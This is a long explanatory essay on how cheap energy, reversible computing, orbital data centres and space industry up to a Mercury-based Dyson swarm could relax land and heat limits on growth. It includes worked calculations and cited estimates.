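Cheap electricity might greatly reduce the land needed to produce food. Eight billion people eat about 1 terawatt of food energy. If factories could convert electricity into food energy at 10% efficiency, perhaps by feeding hydrogen to edible microbes, 10 terawatts of electricity could feed everyone. The solar panels to generate it would cover 250,000 square kilometres, compared with the 48 million square kilometres that farms cover now. People may not want to eat this food, but if they could produce it, a shortage of farmland need not cause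 famine.

### Building on the sea, or using nuclear power

The sea covers 361 million square kilometres, nearly two and a half times the area of the land. At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels on a tenth of it would deliver 1.4 petawatts with almost no direct warming. Generating Shulman's 8 petawatts would take 200 million square kilometres of panels, more than half of the sea, or 100 million if the panels were twice as efficient.

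Nobody has built anything like this in the open ocean. A film stapled to the ground costs little because the ground holds it up, while a floating platform has to withstand waves, salt and storms. The extra plastic and steel would lengthen the energy payback time. Calm waters near the equator would be the easiest place to start. Panels would also shade the plankton that most ocean life feeds on. Gaps between them would let some light through, but covering half the sea would surely damage fisheries and much else.

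Nuclear power needs much less land than solar power. A one-gigawatt plant occupies about 3 square kilometres, so a million of them, producing 1 petawatt, would cover an area slightly smaller than India. But they would release 3 petawatts of new heat, which would warm the Earth by about 5 K after feedbacks. Producing the same power from solar panels on ordinary land would take at least 25 million square kilometres and cause about 1 K of warming.

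Uranium would also run short. An ordinary reactor uses around 200 tonnes of natural uranium for each gigawatt-year of electricity, so generating 20 terawatts would use up the roughly 8 million tonnes in identified deposits in two years. Breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into fuel, get about sixty times as much energy from each tonne. With breeders, the 4.5 billion tonnes dissolved in the sea could supply 1 petawatt for more than a thousand years, if engineers could extract it. Nuclear power could therefore spare a lot of farmland and forest, but only for an economy that stayed well below the waste-heat limit.

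## What would reversible computing change?

An economy at the waste-heat limit could keep adding computation if each operation released less heat. Ordinary chips have about eight doublings of efficiency left, after which each operation would still use tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. Reversible computers could in principle use far less, because they avoid erasing information and recover most of the energy in their signals. But they run slowly, so they need more hardware to do the same work.

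### Gates that can run backwards

A computation is logically reversible if its output determines its input. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* gives the AND gate as an example of an irreversible computation. The gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so three pairs of inputs give 0. If the four possible pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits of information and the output carries 0.81. The gate therefore loses 1.19 bits on average, and at room temperature it has to release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

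The Toffoli gate, which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli described in 1980, can compute AND without losing information. It takes three inputs, a, b and c, passes a and b through unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b.

| a, b | Output of AND gate | Output of Toffoli gate with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
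| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The Toffoli gate gives a different output for every input, and putting an output through the gate again restores the input. Engineers can build any computation out of such gates. But each gate passes on input bits along with its answer, so a long program soon has far more leftover bits than results. Landauer considered reversible computing in the 1960s and, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, gave up on it because the leftover bits would fill the computer's memory.

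### Bennett's method

Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found a way round this in 1973. The computer runs the program forwards and keeps every intermediate result. It copies the answer into blank memory, which is a reversible step, and then runs the program backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks. Only the input and the answer remain. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker who retraces a route and removes every footprint.

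The method takes about twice as many steps as the original program, and at the halfway point the memory must hold the whole history. In 1989 Bennett published a version that needs much less memory. The computer runs the first half of the program and saves the result, runs the second half and saves that result, and then runs the first half backwards to clear the first save. That takes three half-runs instead of two, but the computer can split each half in the same way, then each quarter, and so on. The table shows the requirements for a program cut into 1,024 pieces.

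| How the computer groups the pieces | Pieces run in total | Saved states held at once |
|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 32 groups of 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| Groups of 4, in five levels | 16,807 | 16 |
| Groups of 2, in ten levels | 59,049 | 11 |

Groups of 32 seem like a good tradeoff, since they need a sixteenth of the memory and take about twice as long to run. A programmer would often do better than any of these, because many steps in real programs are easy to reverse without a saved copy.

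### Moving charge slowly

Reversible logic saves no energy on a present-day chip, because nearly all the chip's heat comes from the way it moves charge. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* (1997) points out that whether a computation is logically reversible does not determine how much energy the machine releases.

A chip represents a 1 as charge on a wire or transistor, which behaves like a capacitor of capacitance C at voltage V. If the circuit suddenly connects this capacitor to the power supply, the supply delivers CV² of energy. Half becomes heat in the resistance of the wires and transistors, and half stays on the capacitor. To change the 1 to a 0, the circuit dumps the charge to ground, and the second half becomes heat too.

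Suppose instead that the supply voltage rises steadily over a time t. The current is then only CV/t. Heating in a resistance R is the current squared times R, so over the whole ramp

heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

RC is the circuit's response time, and the formula holds when t is much longer. With a ramp 100 times as long as RC, the heat is 1% of CV² instead of 50%. Lowering the voltage equally slowly returns the charge to the supply, where it can be reused. Engineers call this adiabatic switching, after the physics term for a change that exchanges no heat.

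A circuit can recover the charge that stores a bit only if it has some record of whether the charge is there. If the bit is 1, the supply voltage has to fall from V to collect the charge, and if it is 0, there is nothing to collect. A circuit that has lost this information has to dissipate the full signal energy of any charge present, which for present chips is more than a thousand times the Landauer limit, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). Avoiding this loss is the main practical reason to make the logic reversible, long before the Landauer limit itself matters.

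### How fast should a reversible computer run?

In the formula for adiabatic heat, doubling a gate's speed halves the ramp time and doubles the heat per operation. The gate also does twice as many operations per second, so its power quadruples. In *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), Hannah Earley, a physicist who co-founded the reversible-chip company, says that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. That is true of power, but the energy per operation falls only by half. Twice as many chips running at half the speed therefore do the same work using half the electricity.

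Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the extra chips cost. Hanson worked out the cheapest speed. Suppose an owner runs N processors at speed s, pays p for each processor and the space it takes up, and pays qs² for its energy and cooling. The total cost is pN + qNs², and the work done is Ns, so

cost per operation = p/s + qs

Running a reversible computer faster spreads the hardware cost over more operations but raises the energy cost of each one. At speed s, each operation costs p/s in hardware and qs in energy and cooling. The derivative of the total, −p/s² + q, is zero when p = qs², so the cost per operation is lowest when the owner spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. This is why Hanson estimates that cooling pipes would fill about half of a city of computers.

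The cheapest operation costs 2√(pq). If hardware becomes four times cheaper, the best speed halves, and so does the cost of an operation.

Present prices are far from this balance. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 costs ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years. If its heat followed the adiabatic rule, its owner would want to run it about three times faster. Slow reversible chips would make sense today mainly for someone who could not get more power at any reasonable price. They become much more attractive once automated factories make chips cheap.

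### Two doublings of hardware for one of computation

A limit on total heat changes the calculation, because money can no longer buy more power. Let b be the heat that one gate releases each second at a speed of 1. The total heat is then H = bNs². If H is fixed, the speed has to be √(H/bN), and the number of operations per second is

Ns = √(HN/b)

So computation grows only as the square root of the amount of hardware.

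| Hardware | Speed of each gate | Heat per operation | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 32 |

This is a poor return, but adding conventional chips at the same heat limit would give no return. Their heat per operation hardly depends on speed, so the extra chips would have to stay switched off.

Growth would then require more material. If computers alone released 0.6 petawatts, enough to warm the Earth by about 1 K, they would fill 5 billion Blackwell racks. At roughly 1.4 tonnes each, the racks would weigh 7 billion tonnes, or nearly four years of the world's steel production. Ten doublings of this hardware would give five doublings of computation and weigh 7 trillion tonnes, about 80 times the iron in known reserves. Space is less of a problem, because even after ten doublings, racks stacked 100 metres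 high would cover an area about the size of Scotland.

These weights are probably too high, because slow hardware needs much less cooling and power equipment, and the chips weigh very little. But even a tenfold reduction in mass would allow only 1.7 more doublings of computation.

Cheap, slow reversible gates also favour slow minds. A program modelled on the brain could give each neuron its own circuit. Because neurons fire a few times a second and gates can switch billions of times, such a mind could think at human speed on very slow gates. Running a mind a thousand times faster on the same amount of reversible hardware would release a million times as much heat each second, compared with a thousand times as much on conventional chips. For the same heat as the fast mind, a million human-speed minds could do a thousand times as much thinking, but they would need a million sets of hardware.

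Hanson's typical ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, would then be expensive to run, and employers would probably reserve such speeds for urgent work. Slower minds can tolerate longer signal delays, so they would have less reason to crowd into dense cities.

### Can anything break the link between speed and heat?

The square-root rule would matter much less if a device could compute quickly without releasing heat. In *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) looked for the maximum speed any computer could reach under the known laws of physics. Heat has to leave through a computer's outer surface, of area A, while the hardware fills its volume, V. A conventional computer's maximum speed is proportional to A, so in a very large one only the equivalent of an outer shell can do useful work. A reversible computer's maximum speed is proportional to √(AV). If both computers double in every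 dimension, the conventional one can run 4 times as fast and the reversible one 5.7 times as fast.

The second part of Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* restates the result as the square root of heat times mass, as in the formula above. Earley's proof covers quantum and classical machines and builds on a result by Michael Frank.

The obvious way to avoid releasing heat is to build a computer that runs without friction. Edward Fredkin and Toffoli imagined one made of perfectly hard billiard balls on a frictionless table, in which the collisions carry out the logic and nothing slows down. Bennett calculated that tiny changes in the gravitational pull of nearby stars, caused by turbulence in their atmospheres, would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Engineers could keep correcting the paths, but each correction discards information about the error, which releases heat.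 Superconductors carry current without resistance, but Earley doubts that they could compute without losing energy, because switching between states takes them out of their lowest-energy state.

A more promising idea from quantum mechanics is that, in a system completely isolated from its surroundings, the heat from switching falls exponentially as the switching slows down, instead of in simple proportion. Earley discusses simulations by Pidaparthi and Lent in which the heat fell only in proportion once the device could exchange heat with its environment. Earley concludes that the exponential saving is impractical except perhaps in a narrow range of conditions. That range might still be useful for small devices, since the proof is about how performance grows with size and allows some designs to be far better than others at any given size.

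Cold hardware cannot beat the room-temperature Landauer limit once refrigeration is counted, although it might still be very efficient. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that can flip using an estimated five times the Landauer limit. It works at −269 °C, where the limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room, which cancels the advantage. If a real refrigerator needed 500 joules, each flip would use about 35 times the room-temperature limit. That is still far less energy than a present-day transistor uses, but a working processor requires much more than a memory cell.

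### What has Vaire's chip achieved?

Student engineers at MIT, including Frank, built reversible chips in the 1990s. According to Fanatical Futurist, those chips recovered energy inside the circuit but lost it in the external power supply, so they did not necessarily draw less power from the outlet. Vaire set out to fix this. Earley and the entrepreneur Rodolfo Rosini founded the company in 2021, and Frank joined later.

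Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* describes a chip whose voltage follows a trapezoidal wave, rising gradually, staying level, then falling gradually. This wave is both the chip's clock and its power supply. It comes from a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, so the energy that returns from the logic can be reused in the next cycle. Vaire concedes that such chips take up somewhat more silicon and have a lower top speed.

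In an August 2025 test, its first test chip, Ice River, used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board resonant power supply.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives more detailed results. They use the recovery factor, which is the energy the logic handles in each cycle divided by the energy that becomes heat. A conventional chip has a factor of 1. The share of energy recovered is

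share = 1 − 1 / recovery factor

Ice River recovered 44% of the energy with a plain array of capacitors (an energy recovery factor of 1.77) and 29% with an adder (a factor of 1.41). Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, which would have matched the company's claim to Kahn (2025) that its components could halve electricity use.

The 29% is the more informative figure, because an adder does some actual computing. That figure compares a small circuit driven by the resonator with the same kind of circuit driven conventionally. It does not cover memory or the long wires that carry data across a processor, which use much of the energy in AI computing. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple. The chip uses a 22-nanometre process, which was state of the art around 2012. A conventional adder made with today's best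 process would probably use far less energy than Ice River's.

A 29% energy saving is about half a doubling of energy efficiency, so it would hardly matter in a product. The experiment is still important because it shows that a chip can recover more energy than the recovery equipment wastes. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

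Nothing published in 2026 has improved on these figures. In April, Peddie wrote in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* that the company's silicon was still meant as a proof of concept. The news on Vaire's website up to September includes no results from the second chip, which is supposed to be competitive in performance, power and area. In 2025 the company planned to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

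AI chips spend most of their time multiplying, so a reversible multiplier would be a better test than an adder. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, simulated one that uses Bennett's method and found considerable potential for saving energy. Sandia National Laboratories has since developed a family of logic circuits that it describes as perfectly adiabatic, and has made a test chip.

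### Leakage and the cost of making the chips

Transistors leak a little current even when they are doing nothing. A gate that runs at a tenth of the speed leaks for ten times as long during each operation, so below a certain speed, slowing down makes things worse. If each gate releases a constant heat u as well as its switching heat, then the most computation for a given total heat comes at the speed where

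u = bs²

so that half of the heat is leakage. The gain over running at full speed depends on how large the constant heat is to begin with.

| Constant heat, as a share of switching heat at full speed | Best speed | Hardware needed | Gain in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% of full speed | 5.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 1% | 10% | 50 times | 5 times |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5,000 times | 50 times |

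Leakage accounts for a tenth or more of the power in many current processors, and at that level reversible computing would give less than one doubling. Designers could greatly reduce leakage. Raising a transistor's turn-on voltage by about 0.1 volts cuts its leakage roughly tenfold. This makes the transistor slower, but that matters less in a chip designed to run slowly. Cooling the chip also reduces leakage, though refrigeration uses energy.

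The energy needed to make and replace the hardware has the same effect as leakage, since it also ends as heat and does not depend on how fast the chip runs. If making a computer takes 1% of the energy it would use over its life at full speed, the second row of the table applies even if nothing leaks. Fifty times as much hardware would then give a fivefold gain, and any more would reduce total computation. The thousandfold expansion considered earlier would be worthwhile only if leakage and manufacturing together came to no more than about 0.05%. Longer-lasting computers would help, and slow, cool ones might well last longer.

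### Losses in the resonator

The resonator may be the hardest part to improve. A resonator with quality factor Q loses a fraction 2π/Q of its energy in each cycle. If that were the only loss in Ice River's capacitor test, a recovery factor of 1.77 would imply a Q of about 11, which is typical of the tiny coils that fit on a chip. Von Hippel cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones. Recovering enough energy for that gain would take a Q of about 25,000. Quartz crystals reach such values, but on-chip coils fall far short of them.

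Vaire wants to raise the frequency from 500 megahertz to 1 gigahertz. Small coils usually lose a smaller share of their energy per cycle at higher frequencies, but reversible logic saves energy by running slowly, so the resonator and the logic are most efficient at different frequencies. Larger resonators outside the chip could run efficiently at low frequencies, but they would have to send their wave through the chip without distorting it. Ordinary clock amplifiers cannot help because they waste the energy that reversible logic is meant to save.

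### Would the memory still fill up?

*Entropy Control Architectures for Next-Generation Supercomputers* (2017) objects that the information a reversible computer stores tends to grow without limit during any nontrivial program. Bennett's method solves this problem for a program that ends. But a digital mind may run for years, taking in new information and forgetting old, so it eventually has to erase something.

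Occasional erasure takes very little energy. A mind with 10¹⁵ synapses might undo its intermediate results after every step and erase one bit per synapse each second. On chips that use a thousand times the Landauer limit per erasure, these erasures would take 3 milliwatts, compared with 140 watts for a mind on 2026 hardware. Correcting errors also erases bits, but the heat from this would be negligible if one operation in a million went wrong.

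The extra steps are a bigger burden than the erasures. Bennett's basic method doubles the number of operations, and making up for that under a fixed heat limit takes four times the hardware. With groups of 32, it takes about 15 times the hardware. A program would have to save a lot of energy per step to justify this, so designers would probably reverse only the parts of a computation that are easy to undo and accept some erasure in the rest.

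### Would reversible computers arrive by 2035?

In 2013 Hanson predicted that the energy of a gate operation would fall to the Landauer limit by about 2035, and that further progress would then need reversible designs. That now looks too early. If chips still use a thousand times the limit to erase a bit and their efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, they would need another 27 years to reach it. By Ho and colleagues' estimate they will never get there, because a conventional transistor needs at least ten times the limit to switch reliably. (Earley's paper says that ordinary computers use about 10⁸ times the limit, which is close to the figure for a whole arithmetic operation on 2026 hardware.)

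Reversible chips could become worth buying before that point, as soon as the energy they recover is worth more than the extra silicon costs. Vaire's staff believe that all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but they have an interest in thinking so, and conventional chips will keep improving. A few specialised reversible chips seem plausible by 2035, but AI researchers would probably have to speed up chip design considerably for reversible chips to be the norm by then.

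If the 4,000-fold estimate is measured against present chips, it amounts to 12 doublings of efficiency, about four more than conventional chips can still provide. Gaining those four extra doublings by slowing the gates would take eight doublings of hardware, or 256 times as many chips.

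## What would expansion into space change?

Moving computers off the Earth would relax the limits on heat and land far more than better chips could. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times the baseline of 20 terawatts, and less than a billionth of its light reaches the Earth. Several companies already plan to put data centres in orbit, but their more immediate reason is that a satellite doesn't need a grid connection, farmland or the consent of local residents.

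### Orbital data centres in late 2026

SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites, for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy its star puts out.

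The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on November 25. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half the constellation by 2038 and all of it by 2040, according to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) reports that the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and fly 500 to 1,002 kilometres up. SpaceX plans to launch the first in late 2027 with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026).

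SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) puts the power of SpaceX's newest AI satellites at 250 kilowatts each. A million of them would draw 250 gigawatts, which is more than four times the IEA's figure for all the world's data centres in 2025, but only about 1% of the baseline.

Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites in tight formation and link them with lasers. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometre. It projects that the price of launching to low orbit will fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. Google plans to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027.

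GeekWire lists the start-up Starcloud and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin among SpaceX's rivals. Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip in November 2025 and has applied to launch up to 88,000 more. Blue Origin applied in March 2026 to launch up to 51,600. In China, ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites in May 2025. Together, those 12 can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to match five human brains if Carlsmith's central estimate is right.

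Orbital computing is still tiny, and critics doubt that it will grow much. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, says Starmind would take "centuries" to build, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but bases most of the argument on public figures for launches and costs.

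### Cooling a computer in a vacuum

A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, because the vacuum around it is a good insulator. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) nonetheless lists radiative cooling among the attractions of orbit.

A data centre in orbit that draws one gigawatt would need radiators about half the size of its solar panels if the radiators ran at 300 kelvin (27 °C). An ideal surface at that temperature radiates 459 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so each square metre of panel sheds 918 watts, or about 830 if its surface emits 90% as much as an ideal one. The data centre would then need 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so solar panels that convert 30% of it would need to cover 2.5 square kilometres to supply the gigawatt.

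Real radiators also absorb some sunlight and heat from the Earth. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that radiators absorbing 20% as much energy as they emit need 25% more area. Turyshev also allows for ageing panels, pumps and other overheads, and arrives at 2.5 square kilometres of radiator and 5.6 of solar panel per gigawatt.

Hotter radiators can be smaller. A radiator at 350 kelvin needs only 54% of the area of one at 300 kelvin to shed the same heat, but the chips have to be hotter still for heat to flow to it. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said that AI chips can run at 370 kelvin, which would make them only 20 kelvin hotter than the radiator.

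Computers in orbit can be cooled, but the equipment adds weight. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates that a five-kilogram radiator measuring two metres by three could shed about 2 kilowatts of heat, which works out to 2.5 kilograms of radiator per kilowatt. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels, so that one sheet collects the light, does the computing and sheds the heat. This would remove the need for pumps and long pipes.

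### How much would it cost to launch?

The cost of getting a data centre into orbit depends on its mass per kilowatt. Musk has said a tonne of satellite could supply 100 kilowatts of computing, which is 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. The table uses 10 and 40, with an assumed payload of 200 tonnes for each of SpaceX's Starship rockets.

| Mass per kilowatt | Launch cost per kilowatt at $200/kg | At $3,400/kg, about today's Falcon 9 price | Launches to add 100 GW a year |
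|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | $2,000 | $34,000 | 5,000 |
| 40 kg | $8,000 | $136,000 | 20,000 |

The New Carlisle site cost about $32,000 per kilowatt, including chips. By comparison, orbit is too expensive for ordinary computing at today's launch prices, but at $200 per kilogram, launch would be a modest part of the total cost. Starcloud once assumed $30 per kilogram, though its chief executive cited $500 in March, according to Canales's newsletter.

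Turyshev compares the cost of building and launching a satellite with the cost of the parts of a ground data centre that it would replace, such as the buildings, cooling and power supply. Those parts cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If the satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching it must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match the ground. In four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs about one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground.

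According to Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on the ground. The ratio is nearer five compared with the sunniest deserts, where sunlight averages about 250 watts per square metre. But electricity is only about a tenth of what an H100 costs its owner over five years, so even free power would save little. The stronger case for orbit is that it avoids batteries, waits for grid connections and permits.

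Rocket launches are also limited. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. At 200 tonnes per launch, 145 launches could add 0.7 to 2.9 gigawatts a year. Launching a million 250-kilowatt satellites would take 86 to 345 years at that rate, so Amazon's estimate of "centuries" is about right if launches never increase. If launches doubled every year, it would take six to eight years. That growth would be remarkable for rockets, but it would only match the growth of an economy that was also doubling every year.

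### Radiation, repairs and slow links

Fast particles from the Sun and deep space wear chips out and flip bits in their memory. Chips hardened against radiation are several generations behind ordinary ones, so orbital data centres would have to use ordinary chips. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam. According to van Berkel's account of the test in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), the chip would absorb about 750 rads in five years behind ten millimetres of aluminium, a dose Google considers acceptable. Turyshev's figure for a similar orbit is higher, at about 5,000 rads, mainly because it assumes thinner shielding.

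Flipped bits are easier to deal with, since error-correcting codes catch most of them. A digital mind in orbit could also save its state often and resume from the last copy after a crash.

Failed hardware is a bigger cost, because no technician can replace it. Turyshev calculates that if 10% of satellites fail each year over a five-year mission, each unit of computing costs 27% more. If chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, the penalty rises to 93%, because the satellites keep their original chips. Repair robots would help with both problems by replacing failed parts and installing newer chips.

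Satellites in low orbit last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year left enough aluminium oxide to change temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C and alter the ozone hole. Musk's target of launching a million tonnes a year would eventually mean a hundred times that mass burning up each year. The FCC declined to carry out an environmental review.

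The most serious technical limit may be the links between satellites. Training a large AI model on 8,000 racks requires all of them to exchange results constantly. Van Berkel compared a ground data centre with 8,000 satellites joined by lasers like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The satellites could exchange data only about a three-thousandth as fast, even in the better of two layouts, and training would cost at least a hundred times as much. Van Berkel calls this a rough estimate, and Google hopes for links a hundred times faster. Running a trained model in space looks much more promising, because the model can fit on one satellite.

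The same is true of digital minds. On 2026 hardware, a 250-kilowatt satellite could run about 1,800 minds at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or one emulation at 10¹⁸. An emulation at 10²² would need about 5,600 satellites, and its neurons would have to signal one another over slow links between them.

### Does the heat stay off the Earth?

Power beamed down from orbit ends up as heat on the ground. A computer in orbit can instead send its results to the ground and radiate its heat into space. In low orbit, some of that heat still reaches the Earth, which fills about 30% of the sky at 600 kilometres.

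Most designs put the satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and gets almost constant sunlight. A panel facing the Sun in this orbit is edge-on to the ground, and about a quarter of the infrared it emits hits the Earth. The satellite has to radiate away all the solar energy it absorbs, about three joules for each joule of electricity. Roughly 0.8 joules of heat would therefore reach the Earth per joule of electricity, nearly all from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet. Solar panels on ordinary land add 0.6 joules of heat for the same amount of electricity.

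The added heat is trivial for 250 gigawatts of computing in low orbit, but a petawatt there would warm the Earth about as much as a petawatt of solar power on the ground. Higher orbits solve this problem. At 36,000 kilometres, where television satellites fly, the Earth fills only 0.6% of the sky, and the added heat falls below 0.02 joules for each joule used for computing.

An even better place for solar panels is about 1.5 million kilometres towards the Sun, where a satellite can stay between the Sun and the Earth. Roughly 3 million square kilometres of panels there would block 2% of the Earth's sunlight and generate over a petawatt. The shading would offset 2.4 petawatts of waste heat on the ground, and the electricity would run fifty times the baseline in space.

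### Factories on the Moon and asteroids

Launching that much from Earth would be very hard. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a petawatt of satellites weighs 40 billion tonnes, or 200 million Starship loads. Launching them all in one year would take six launches a second. A Starship burns roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant, which releases about 300 megajoules per kilogram of cargo, so launching at that rate would release about 380 terawatts of heat. That is more than half the heat output that would warm the Earth by 1 °C.

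Launch fuel also lengthens the energy payback time. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a satellite would take four and a half months to generate as much energy as its launch used, compared with ten days for Binder's entire ground-based solar power system, including batteries and long power lines.

The Moon is a much better source of heavy parts than Earth. Escaping its gravity takes 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 63 from Earth. Because the Moon has no air, an electric track could launch cargo straight into space, an idea that the physicist Gerard O'Neill promoted in the 1970s. If the track were 50% efficient, equipment weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt of output would generate the energy used to launch it in less than three days. Lunar soil is about 20% silicon by weight and has plenty of aluminium and iron, so it could provide the material for panels, frames and cables. Earth would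 supply the chips, which weigh little.

The harder problem is building factories that can build more factories. A 1980 NASA study proposed a 100-tonne lunar "seed" factory that would copy itself in a year. Philip Metzger and colleagues modelled a more gradual approach in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). The first machines make only crude parts, and each generation makes a larger share of the next one's parts. In the model, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years produces a lunar industry of 156 tonnes that no longer needs supplies from Earth. Landing 41 tonnes produces one of up to 40,000 tonnes.

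Both studies make optimistic assumptions about how few kinds of machine such an industry would need. On Earth, Binder's minimal solar power system takes 36 kinds of industrial plant, many of which use water or air, and making chips requires far more. A lunar industry that imported its chips and a few scarce materials would be much easier to start, and could still grow quickly as long as Earth kept supplying them.

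Asteroids contain water, carbon and metals that the Moon lacks, and have almost no gravity, but they are far away. If all the material for a system with a ten-day payback time spent two years in transit, its shortest doubling time would rise from a week to over five months. It would be better to get most of the material from the Moon and use asteroids for whatever the Moon can't provide.

### Taking Mercury apart

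Using most of the Sun's output would take a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun. The best-known plan for building one is in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. *Eternity in Six Hours* uses Mercury as the raw material because the planet is close to the Sun, is rich in metal and has fairly weak gravity.

The scheme starts with one square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury. Their power runs machines that mine rock, launch it into orbit and turn it into more collectors, which send power back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

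- collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful energy
- a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off the planet
- half of Mercury's mass is usable
- it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four. Half of Mercury's mass is enough to build a complete shell of collectors around the Sun at the planet's present orbit. The shell would weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, about the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

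Their assumptions imply an energy payback time of 1.6 days. The delay formula used earlier for solar power, g × T × e^(gτ) = 1, then gives a doubling time of about eight months. Growing from one square kilometre to a full shell takes 55 doublings, or 36 years. Adding the last five years of construction to this matches their figure. The table shows what happens if their assumptions are wrong.

| Assumptions | Doubling time | Time to full swarm |
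|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 months | 36 years |
| Ten times as much energy per collector | 12 months | 55 years |
| Ten years from rock to collector | 14 months | 64 years |
| One year from rock to collector | 2 months | 10 years |

The result depends much more on the five-year delay, which is a guess, than on the energy. The scheme also leaves out the energy and material that go into the factories. Including them more than tripled the shortest doubling time of Binder's simplest solar design.

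Heat would also limit how fast Mercury could be dismantled. About two-thirds of the planet would have to be removed in the final year. If 1% of the energy used to lift that material turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 3,500 kelvin, hot enough to boil iron. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin would lengthen the work to around two centuries.

Thinner collectors would avoid most of this. At 100 grams per square metre, the weight of Binder's plastic film, the swarm would need less than 3% of Mercury's mass. Lifting that much within the same heat limit would take about six years. Mercury has little hydrogen for making plastic, so the film would probably have to be metal or silicon. Building a swarm within a century of the first self-copying factory still seems physically possible, though nobody has shown that such a factory can be built.

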